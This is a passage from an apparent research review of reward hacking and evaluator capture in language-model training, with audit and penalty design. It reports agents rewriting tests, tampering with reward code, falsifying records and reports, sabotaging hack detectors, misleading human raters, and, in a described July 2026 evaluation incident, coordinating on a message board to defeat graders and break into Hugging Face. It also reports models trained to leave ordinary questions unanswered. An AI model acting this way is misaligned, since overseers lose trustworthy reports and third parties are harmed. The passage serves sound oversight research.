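The reinforcement learning runs covered the four combinations of Qwen and Llama. The table gives the capture index at the end of training and the results of two tests, one of ordinary factual questions and one of questions about things that do not exist.

| Model | Evaluator | Capture index | Correct answers | Questions left unanswered | Invents details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
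| Qwen | None (before training) | – | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None (before training) | – | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Between 41 and 66 percent of the proxy gain was rent. This share varied little with the evaluator but greatly with the model. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher figures for Llama to a weaker starting model that had less real quality to gain from this training.

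Most of the rent came late in training. In the first run with a Qwen model and a Qwen evaluator, the index was 0.07 at step 50 and 0.39 at step 600. The gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed level. Deadweight loss did not exceed 0.10 standard deviations in any of the four combinations, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the rent was mostly a transfer.

That conclusion is too favorable. Their deadweight loss counts only a fall in quality and leaves out the resources used to pursue the rent, which Tullock argued should also count as a loss from monopoly. The last 230 steps of that first run, more than a third of the total, used computing power without a measurable gain in quality. Answers also grew from about 220 tokens (word fragments) to between 308 and 847, which cost more to produce and take longer to read.

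An average can also hide serious damage. The Llama model trained against the Llama evaluator went from answering 35 percent of factual questions correctly to 2 percent, but its average gold reward on ordinary prompts barely fell from its peak. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a similar pattern in robots, which completed more tasks overall while one kind of failure became more common. An overseer should therefore calculate the index separately for each kind of task that matters.

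### What each evaluator rewarded

To find out where the unearned reward came from, Wang and colleagues looked for pairs of answers to the same prompt with nearly equal gold rewards but very different proxy rewards. The differences between such answers show which features the evaluator scores more highly than their quality warrants. In 228 pairs, the overrated answers tended to have more formatting, bulleted lists, closing summaries and lists of outside resources. An overseer could make the same comparison with a modest number of expert verdicts.

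They then removed one feature at a time from the trained models' answers and scored them again. Formatting accounted for 35 percent of the rent when a Qwen model trained against the Qwen evaluator, but for at most 4 percent under the Llama evaluator. All eight features accounted for 6 to 30 percent of the rent, depending on the combination. Length was associated with another 14 to 30 percent, though this partly overlaps with formatting. At least half of the rent therefore came from something other than the visible features a developer would probably check first.

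Some of the unearned reward came from content that neither evaluator could check. Wang and colleagues asked models about 300 invented studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies, such as a "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". An honest model would have replied that it could not verify them. Among the starting models' answers, the Qwen evaluator scored confident inventions about half a standard deviation or more above honest replies, while the gold reward scored them about one standard deviation below. Models trained against the Qwen evaluator invented details in 97 to 100 percent of cases.

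However, the starting models already did so in 83 and 95 percent of cases, so training made an existing fault nearly universal. Training against the Llama evaluator changed behavior far more. That evaluator favored responses that looked diligent, and models trained against it left 67 and 98 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how the user could look up the answer.

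These results support the claim that models learn the behaviors their evaluator scores too highly, but the evaluator's scores before training did not fully predict what the model learned. On the starting Llama model's answers, the Llama evaluator scored inventions 0.56 standard deviations above honest uncertainty, yet training against it cut inventions from 95 to 30 percent. This is probably because the comparison left out a third kind of answer, telling the user where to look, which the evaluator scored even higher. An overseer should measure again how the evaluator scores each kind of answer as the model's answers change.

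Other evaluators have other flaws that a model can exploit. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

#### Why sycophancy did not grow

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with users even when they are wrong. Wang and colleagues took 300 factual questions and added a remark to each in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Both evaluators gave about the same score whether or not the model agreed with the user, although the gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower when it did. Sycophantic answers therefore carried rent, or unearned reward. But training did not make the models noticeably more sycophantic, because agreeing more often would not have raised their scores.

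*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, instead reports that training on human feedback increases sycophancy. The two findings are compatible because the preferences came from different sources. People tend to prefer answers that support their views, so a reward model trained on their choices learns to score agreement highly. In the testbed, the preferences came from gold reward models, which scored false agreement lower. Wang and colleagues expect sycophancy to grow under an evaluator that rewards it, so their result should not reassure a developer who uses ratings from ordinary users.

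### Evaluators from the model's own family

An evaluator with the same pretraining as the model it evaluates might have the same blind spots and be easier to exploit, much as a regulator recruited from an industry might favor that industry. Shared pretraining might also help the evaluator detect the model's exploits, which would make it harder to fool.

Neither turned out to be true in the testbed. Evaluators gave their own family's answers 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations more rent than other evaluators did, but this premium existed before any selection and hardly changed when the evaluator could choose among 256 answers instead of one. In best-of-n selection, the capture index differed by at most 2.7 percentage points between evaluators from the same family and those from other families. Under reinforcement learning, the estimated difference was practically zero at the largest drift that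 best-of-n selection reached, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. These experiments therefore rule out a large effect but not a small one.

A fixed premium has little influence on training because the training method scores each answer against the same model's other answers to the same prompt. If every answer gets an extra 0.1, the differences between them stay the same. The premium matters when an allocator compares agents from different families. If two agents do equally good work and each agent's scores have a standard deviation of 1, an extra 0.1 makes the favored agent score higher about 53 percent of the time.

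In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of favoritism directly by having four families of language models judge one another's answers in 9,312 comparisons. Support for a family's answers was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher when the judge came from that family. When the researchers held the answers fixed and changed the judge, the Qwen and Yi judges both favored their own family by 7.6 points. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for others misleadingly made the Qwen judge look strongly biased and the Yi judge unbiased, mainly because Qwen wrote better answers.

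Familiarity explains part of the family effect. Judges favored text they would have been likely to write themselves, and adjusting for this shrank the effect by 61 percent. Wang and colleagues also found that familiarity explained part of the premium in their testbed. Pretraining may contribute in other ways. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models kept differences in values that came from their base models, even after training on identical data. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Llama preferred "Freedom".

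A shared source of training data may matter more than a shared family. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favored models trained on text the judges had written, with an average bias score of 23.6 percent. The score fell to 8.9 percent when a different model from the same series had written the text, and to 2.8 percent when the writer came from another series in the same family. Wang and colleagues excluded this effect by training every evaluator on the same mixed pool, so their finding of no extra exploitation applies only where developers train evaluators that way.

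### How a penalty for drifting limits the harm

Developers usually discourage a model from moving too far from its starting point. They subtract a penalty from the reward for each answer:

training reward = proxy reward − β·log(p_new / p_start)

Here p_new is the probability that the model in training writes this answer, p_start is the probability that the starting model writes it, and β now stands for the strength of the penalty. The logarithm averaged over the model's answers is the model's drift, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats. Training favors a further trick only if it raises the proxy reward by more than it raises the penalty. Wang and colleagues set β to 0.005, and their models drifted between 112 and 261 nats by the end, so the average penalty reached roughly 0.6 to 1.3 standard deviations.

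They credit this penalty with preventing a collapse in quality. In a run with a weaker penalty, the gold reward fell by 0.067 from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 in runs with stronger ones. This is weak evidence, because losses under the normal setting ranged from 0 to 0.10, and 0.067 falls within that range. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early, in that it limited how far the model drifted but did not improve the quality reached at a given amount of drift. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly describes the penalty as a last-resort hedge that does not fix the faulty reward.

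The penalty can also fail when an evaluator gives a few rare answers enormous scores, a case that *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) discusses. Suppose one answer in a million scores a million points. If training makes it a hundred times as common, the average score rises by about 99 points, but the drift is less than 0.001 nats, so the penalty barely increases.

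In another experiment, the penalty did not solve the problem even though the reward was accurate. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The model's reward kept rising in training while its results on a separate mathematics competition got worse. Ordinary penalties only delayed the decline, and a very strong one prevented it but stopped the model from improving. The penalty discourages answers that the starting model would rarely give, but it does little to stop a model from abandoning good methods and relying on a few familiar shortcuts. An overseer who sees scores rise and then quality fall therefore can't conclude from this alone that the model is getting unearned reward from a faulty evaluator.

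### How much more data and retraining help

The amount of data an evaluator was trained on affected the capture index much more than its model family did. When evaluators chose the best of 64 answers, the index averaged 0.42 for those trained on 5,000 comparisons, 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000. Wang and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with reinforcement learning. The Qwen evaluator in their reinforcement learning runs was trained on only 3,000 comparisons, so evaluators trained on more might well have produced less rent than the reported 41 to 66 percent.

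Further data brings diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the improvement in true quality that an evaluator can support. It grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the drift that the developer allows. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit. If K is the larger, the additional drift gives the model room to exploit the evaluator without any prospect of better work. Developers should therefore let the permitted drift grow only with the logarithm of the data. On the bare formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the possible gain by only about 40 percent.

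Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and evaluators of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using best-of-n selection and a similar reweighting of existing answers. The formula fitted well, though a version with log M in place of its square root did almost as well for the smallest evaluator. The tests show more clearly that gains rise far more slowly than the amount of data.

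Developers can also collect new comparisons on the trained model's latest answers and retrain the evaluator. Gao and colleagues' curve predicts that k rounds of this will add βd·log k to the gold reward, so each round adds less than the one before. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found this pattern in practice in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their evaluators became harder to exploit over four rounds, but most of the improvement came in the first three, and a little overoptimization remained. They got the best results by keeping all the old comparisons and restarting the language model from its original version each round, since a model that had learned to exploit its evaluator often failed to recover.

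Retraining does not always make an evaluator more robust. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), an evaluator that learned only from an expert's numerical scores was overoptimized within 200 steps in every round, despite retraining. An evaluator that also learned from the expert's written comments was significantly more robust.

### Whether the gold reward is good enough

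All these measurements depend on the gold reward, which in most of the experiments is a model's score. The calculation misses rent from any error the gold model shares with the evaluator, and it counts real quality as rent when the evaluator correctly rewards something the gold model fails to reward. Wang and colleagues' two gold models agree, but this is only partly reassuring because they come from the same series of reward models and may have learned the same mistakes. The Gemma judges are more independent, but they are also language models and may share some of the same errors.

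Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Auditor* that high accuracy on a standard test can hide weaknesses that appear only when a user makes typing errors or an answer is in a different format or language. Gao and colleagues add that even human raters may choose an answer that only appears to be what they wanted, and that no experiment with an artificial gold reward can measure this error. An overseer who uses the capture index should have experts check a random sample of answers from the start and end of training, because a gold model may be accurate on early answers but not on late ones.

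The small size of the models is another reason for caution. Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter model overoptimized no more than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but they compared only these two sizes. Wang and colleagues examined three public series of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Heavy formatting became 15 to 24 percentage points more common when developers trained the models on preferences, then stayed level during a final stage that used checkable rewards and no reward model. Larger models therefore pick up one of the same habits, but these results don't show how much of their reward is rent.

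The rent in these experiments still comes from reward hacking within fixed rules, since a search of 46,500 answers found no text addressed to the grader. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. A low capture index is therefore weak evidence about how a more capable agent would treat an evaluator it could persuade or a score it could edit.

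## Checking whether agents tamper with rewards or mislead evaluators

An agent that can edit its tests or write to its judge has more ways to get unearned reward than a model scored by a fixed formula. An overseer can measure how much each method added to the score by scoring the same job several times. Suppose a model judge reads a coding agent's test results and final report and gives the job 90 points. The overseer restores the original tests and reruns them, and the judge gives 70. When the overseer also replaces the agent's report with a neutral list of changes, the judge gives 60. An expert who studies the program thinks it is worth 50. Reward tampering gained the agent 20 points and evaluator manipulation gained it 10. The other 10 unearned points came from flaws in the tests or the judge that the agent didn't introduce.

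The cheating rates evaluators publish usually combine all of these. A single rate may include both agents that looked up an answer and agents that rewrote their scores, whether or not the attempt worked.

### The theoretical case for tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, by Tom Everitt and colleagues, uses causal diagrams to work out when an agent gains by tampering. An agent that plans to get as much reward as possible has reason to change the program that computes its reward, if its actions can do so. Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that predicts the consequences of its plans as usual but scores them with its current reward function. Such an agent gives a plan no credit for the higher rewards that a rewritten function would award.

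Even with this remedy, an agent may resist a developer who wants to correct its reward function, because the correction would score badly under its current one. It may also leave the function unchanged but feed it false information, and preventing that requires a further design change. A more basic problem is that the remedy can't be applied to most language models, because they don't plan with an explicit reward function.

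Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably tamper with its reward even if its designers could measure exactly what they wanted. They imagine a box that accurately displays how well the world is going as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. Everything the agent has seen so far is consistent with its reward being either the number on the box or whatever number the camera reads. The agent can test which is right by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It receives a reward of 1, so it learns that controlling the camera yields more reward than improving the world. It then has a reason to stop anyone from taking the card away.

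The argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of explanations for what it observes.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of an experiment.
3. It has no strong built-in preference for the explanation its designers intended.
4. The experiment costs little.
5. Some way of taking control of the reward exists among the actions open to the agent.
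6. The agent can beat people who try to stop it.

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) disputes the starting point, arguing that training need not produce an agent that plans to get reward. If a model never tampered during training, training never strengthened tampering. The third assumption is also open to doubt for language models, which learn from human writing what people usually mean by a task before they receive any reward. The fourth fails if the operator would shut the agent down after a single suspicious experiment. These objections make tampering less certain, but they don't rule it out for a model that happened to tamper during training or learned a general habit of pursuing scores.

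### Tampering in training experiments

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024), from Anthropic, was the first well-known test of whether such a habit could spread. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that an unfinished job looked finished. They then gave it a new task where it could reach the code that computed its own reward. The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and in seven of those it also altered the tests that might have revealed the change. A version without the special training never changed its reward in 100,000 trials. Retraining the model not to flatter users made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it. The result shows that tampering can grow out of milder habits, but it gives little indication of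 how often this would happen in ordinary training, because the researchers had built the tasks to reward gaming.

A year later, Anthropic ran an experiment closer to ordinary training. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues had a model read documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks from the company's real training runs that they knew it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to behave badly on unrelated tests. When researchers asked it to help write software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of cases, and its detectors were only 65 percent as effective as those of a normal model.

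That sabotage is more relevant to capture than the cheating, because the model was weakening a future evaluator even though nothing in the task rewarded it for doing so. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it continued to misbehave in agent tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there helped most. It still cheated, but the wider misbehavior fell by 75 to 90 percent. One plausible explanation is that permission keeps the model from seeing its cheating as rule-breaking, so it learns the specific cheat without learning to break rules in general.

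Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, built a small testbed that shows when a model turns to tampering with its tests. They trained two models, of 3 and 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models could also rewrite the test function, though no prompt suggested it.

Both models tried rewriting the tests from the first step, but mostly failed because the rewritten tests still contained checks that their programs could not pass. After about 10 steps they switched to honest attempts, which seldom succeeded because the problems were so hard. From about step 25 they returned to tampering, now with tests that checked nothing, and this soon became their main approach. The same three phases appeared in five repetitions with each model.

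Wu and Tang then varied how much the models could gain from honest work. On easier problems, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them properly and never went back to tampering, while the weaker model still went back to it. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count toward training at each step, both models returned to tampering sooner, and sooner still under tighter limits. This is what one would expect from comparing the returns to work and to influence. The testbed also separates inclination from ability, since these models were inclined to tamper at step 0 but needed 25 steps to learn how.

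The same experiment offers a way to detect tampering from the model's internal activity. Wu and Tang took pairs of sentences that differed only in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut, and recorded how the model's internal activity differed between them. They used that difference to give every attempt a shortcut score. A randomly chosen tampering attempt scored higher than a randomly chosen non-tampering attempt 97 percent of the time. Features such as wordiness and formality did little better than chance. Similar scores for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked tampering less closely, which suggests that the models were taking an easy route more than trying to deceive an evaluator. The method needs access to the model's internals, and much larger models may not represent shortcuts so simply. Wu and Tang point out that if an overseer controls the environment, making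 the tests read-only is easier than using this method.

### The OpenAI evaluation of July 2026

The largest known case of agents targeting their evaluator happened outside any planned experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI was using 898 tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a target program and return a secret string as proof. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that no model has solved 198 of these tasks. Agents that met an impossible task began looking for other ways to pass, and some discovered that a service that supplied software packages to all the agents could also carry messages.

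For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI going through the records. Two of them work at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research. Of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 found the message board, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents broke into parts of its production systems and copied private code. According to OpenAI, 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198 unsolved ones.

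Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the secret strings without exploiting the intended weakness. But they wrongly believed that the scorer also read each transcript to check how the agent had obtained its string. From the evening of July 9 until the attack on Hugging Face began, most of the activity on the board was aimed at defeating this nonexistent check. Agents looked for ways to swap the target program for an easier one, alter the records of what they had done, and interfere with the grading.

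#### Whether they wanted answers or the scorer

OpenAI describes the agents as attacking Hugging Face to find solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think that learning how the scorer worked mattered more. They had an AI model classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 percent and solutions or transcripts as the main motive for about 30 percent.

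The difference matters to an overseer because stealing an answer leaves the evaluator unchanged, while studying the scorer in order to fool it is preparation for tampering or manipulation. The evidence favors Wijk and colleagues, but only moderately. They had no time to check the classifications in detail, and they found the two motives hard to tell apart in many transcripts. They also had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors, and they could not rule out that these agents misled them. But the evidence from the earlier work on the board doesn't depend on classifying motives, since most of the tasks the agents assigned one another there were about making a false pass look genuine.

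Their behavior resembles the experiment with the card and the camera. The agents had competing ideas about how the scorer worked and ran trials to test them. Some arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after their own run had ended, at the risk of spoiling their own submission. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne assumed that an agent would lose little by running such trials. That seemed true for many of these agents, because they believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway.

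#### How far this was rent-seeking

A pass on an impossible task is a rent, since no work could justify it, and the agents put a great deal of effort into getting it. The event is therefore good evidence that agents will put effort into influencing an evaluator when honest work cannot earn a pass, but much weaker evidence about the rest of rent-seeking theory.

The agents were not competing. One agent's pass took nothing away from another, so they had no reason to spend resources against each other, and the formulas for rent dissipation do not apply. Most of the damage fell on Hugging Face, which was not part of the evaluation. Rent-seeking theory covers what rivals and their targets spend on a prize, and an overseer who counted only that spending would miss most of the damage here.

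The agents were also less selfish than the theory assumes, and Wijk and colleagues saw little free-riding. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own task, and some ended their own runs to test an idea for the others. Other agents pressed them to do so, arguing that their own chances were already gone. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether copies of one model would free-ride on each other, and it suggests that free-riding is a poor safeguard. OpenAI suspects that this behavior came from training in which agents earned reward by collaborating through an official tool.

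The event also doesn't amount to capture. A large group of agents stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, probably before they could submit anything, and nobody knows whether their plans would have raised their scores. The agents did collect credentials and gain access to other computers, but the investigators say they did this to get a pass or to help other agents, which is different from wanting resources for their own sake.

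Brennan and colleagues note that the agents' actions cannot establish how they came to behave that way. OpenAI offers part of an explanation. It reviewed the training runs that had contributed to the main model and found that agents had received reward for cheating and had cheated more often as training went on. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a hidden piece of software gained access to the original, copied it and earned full credit. This fits the idea that training reinforces cheating that earns reward, but OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes those rewards and shows that the behavior disappears.

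#### What the records can prove

The event also suggests that transcripts may be unreliable. At least 20 percent of the agents in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in altering their records. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All of these entries were small and obvious tests. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors see. These findings are hard to reconcile unless the investigators and the graders were reading different records, and neither account establishes whether they were. An auditor should keep at least one log that the agent's environment cannot write to.

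According to both accounts, the agents wanted to fool automated graders and showed little interest in fooling people. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. A few agents showed restraint. One recognized the attack as malicious and did not take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it regarded this as social engineering. Many more said the attack was outside their task but carried on.

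#### How cheating spreads

The agents on the board had all seen others cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments that show how much this matters, with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated.

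Rejecting the cheat only partly helped, since 34 percent of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned it down. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record. Seventy percent of them cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents whose earlier record had also been empty. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbor to neighbor. An overseer who catches a cheat should therefore remove it from anything other agents can read, because they can still learn how it works even if it is marked as rejected.

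### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It compares 20 models on ordinary tasks that offer a chance to cheat, and the models' cheating rates differ greatly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tests, which cover 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeat each variant five times.

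| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These rates cover more than tampering. Gray Swan counts an agent that interferes with the scorer, but also one that reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose or oversteps a limit. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was using, which is bad work but doesn't act on an evaluator. The published figure is also an average over 25 scenarios, so a model with a rate of 8 percent might cheat occasionally in all of them, or every time in two and never in the others. The difference matters a lot to an operator whose own tasks resemble those two.

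*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), looks at hacking tasks instead. AISI had a language model read the transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and mark any action that broke the rules or went beyond the task. Every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, and the true rates may be higher because the monitoring model misses cases. Some models looked up solutions online. Others attacked systems outside the test or probed the evaluation software for the answer, which is closer to tampering. In the most striking case, a model given a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems from a computer elsewhere on the internet. It set off a security alert but did no damage.

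The AISI case, the OpenAI incident and Wu and Tang's testbed all involve impossible or nearly impossible tasks. Overseers can check for such tasks before they look for bad motives. If no agent has ever passed a task honestly, a sudden pass deserves a close look.

### Training on human approval

When people grade the work, an agent can gain by making its mistakes harder to see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual training on human preferences, teaches models to do this. The models answered questions about long stories and wrote programs, and people had three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct.

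People approved more of the models' answers after training, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the story questions and 18.3 for the programs. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests a reviewer was likely to try. Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. A method that detects models deliberately trained to deceive did not work on these.

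The time limit explains part of the result, since a reviewer with an hour would catch more. But most human review of AI work is hurried, and training rewarded the models for whatever got past hurried reviewers. The definition of evaluator manipulation used here does not require intent to deceive, and with or without that intent, the principal accepts a program that does not work.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy-like conversations and travel booking. The models learned to tell users what earned a good rating, for example by claiming that a booking had gone through when it had failed. The researchers prefer the term "feedback gaming" for this behavior. In some runs, only 2 percent of users responded well to manipulation, and the models learned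 to recognize and manipulate those users while treating everyone else properly.

Such targeting makes random checks much less effective. If 2 percent of users are susceptible, an auditor who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36 percent chance of seeing none from those users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the manipulation too. The researchers tried mixing in safety training and using another model to filter out manipulative conversations. This sometimes worked, but in other cases the models learned subtler forms of manipulation that got past the filter.

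Both studies used models that are small by present standards, and Williams and colleagues did not study real users. Later evidence from real work points the same way but suggests that severe cases are uncommon. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, analyzed 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2 percent of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2 percent. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their changes. Another deleted a test that it could not get to pass, then reported that it had converted all the tests. This was both tampering and manipulation, and the overseer would have needed to compare the report with the files to notice either. The study does not show whether training on approval caused the behavior.

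Asking the agent whether it cheated cannot replace that comparison. When AISI questioned models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not reliably admit to them, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often contained nothing about the cheating either. Some models may have misunderstood the rules, but an overseer who relies on self-reports gets incomplete information either way.

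### Whether more capable models do it more

AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and attributes the differences mainly to how developers train their models. Gray Swan's results fit this. According to Faisal, the seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make some of the most capable models.

However, the rate does not necessarily fall with each new version. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked systems outside its task more often than two predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Two months later, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest rate on Gray Swan's tracker. OpenAI may have improved the model in between, but the tests differ too much to show a trend. AISI simulated hacking evaluations and switched off the filters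 that normally block such activity, while Gray Swan used everyday tasks.

A single model's inclination to cheat can also vary a great deal. In the ExploitGym runs, OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more room to reason. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task, and found that the rate could be more than a hundred times lower with the instructions and software used in its products than with the bare setup used for research. A cheating rate therefore describes a model in a particular setting, and an operator who changes the instructions, the time allowed or the task difficulty needs to measure it again.

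Ability is easier to predict, because a better programmer finds more weaknesses in a test script and a better writer produces a more convincing report. The harm to the principal depends on how often an agent tries to influence its evaluator, multiplied by how often it succeeds. Suppose an old model tries in 8 percent of jobs and succeeds in one attempt out of 20, while a new one tries in only 1 percent but succeeds in half of its attempts. The published cheating rate has fallen by seven-eighths, yet the share of jobs with a falsified result has risen from 0.4 to 0.5 percent. The new model's cases will also be harder for the overseer to detect, since failed attempts leave the most obvious traces.

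## Setting audits and penalties

An overseer that finds agents influencing their evaluators can check more of their work and penalize what it finds. The usual starting point for deciding how much checking is enough is Gary Becker's 1968 article on crime and punishment. As Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Becker treated an offense as a calculation, in which a rational person weighs the gain against the chance of getting caught and the severity of the punishment. A penalty deters influence when

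p × F > G

where p is the chance of getting caught, F is the penalty and G is what the agent gains over honest work. If the gain is 10 and audits catch 10 percent of cases, the penalty must exceed 100. If each audit misses half of the influence it examines, the penalty must exceed 200. An overseer that also takes back the gain when it catches the agent needs a penalty of only 90, because the agent then keeps the 10 only nine times in ten.

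In this model, a 10 percent chance of losing 100 deters exactly as well as a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000. Since audits take time and a larger fine costs the overseer almost nothing, rare audits with heavy fines seem better. Whether this holds for AI agents depends on how a penalty affects them.

### What a penalty is for a model

During training, a penalty is a low score, which can work even if the model has no information about penalties. But it works only after an audit has caught the model misbehaving, so it cannot deter a first offense.

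An overseer can also threaten to withdraw an agent from use. This deters an agent that seeks influence and expects the threat, but one that wants only a high score on its current task may ignore it. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a comparison of incidents involving AI agents, found nothing in its record that matches classical deterrence, in which an offender anticipates punishment, but it did find partial evidence that models behave differently when they believe someone is watching.

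Finally, the overseer can take away tools, compute or permissions. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) models oversight as a principal that reads noisy signals, such as logs and test results, and decides whether to restrict the agent's access. Restriction limits the harm an agent can do even if the agent doesn't care about losing access. Its value as a deterrent is limited, because an agent can't lose more than it has. If an agent values its access at 50 and would gain 10 from influence, the threat of restriction will deter it only if the chance of getting caught exceeds 20 percent.

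### Rare heavy fines and frequent light ones

Wang and colleagues tested Becker's prediction about penalties during training, using the Qwen model and Qwen evaluator from their testbed. They sent a random sample of the model's answers to the gold reward models that stood for true quality. Each audited answer received the gold score instead of the evaluator's, minus a fine proportional to any rent above the level that one answer in ten had exceeded before training. The audit rate multiplied by the fine was 1 in all three conditions, so Becker's model predicts the same result in each.

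| Answers audited | Fine per unit of excess rent | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | About 71% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| 5%, with the score corrected but no fine | 0 | 68.0% |

The win rate is how often two judge models preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's. It rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit frequency, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 6.5. Rare, severe audits did barely better than no audits. Most of the gain came from raising audit frequency from 2 to 5 percent, and raising it further to 20 percent added less than a point. With three training runs per condition, the experiment supports avoiding very rare audits more strongly than it supports using very frequent ones.

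Wang and colleagues used outside judges because the audits had made the gold reward part of the training target. Auditing 2 percent of answers cut the capture index (the share of the score gain that the gold reward does not confirm) from 0.41 to 0.20, but the judges saw almost no improvement in the answers. An overseer should judge an audit program by a measure that the program does not use.

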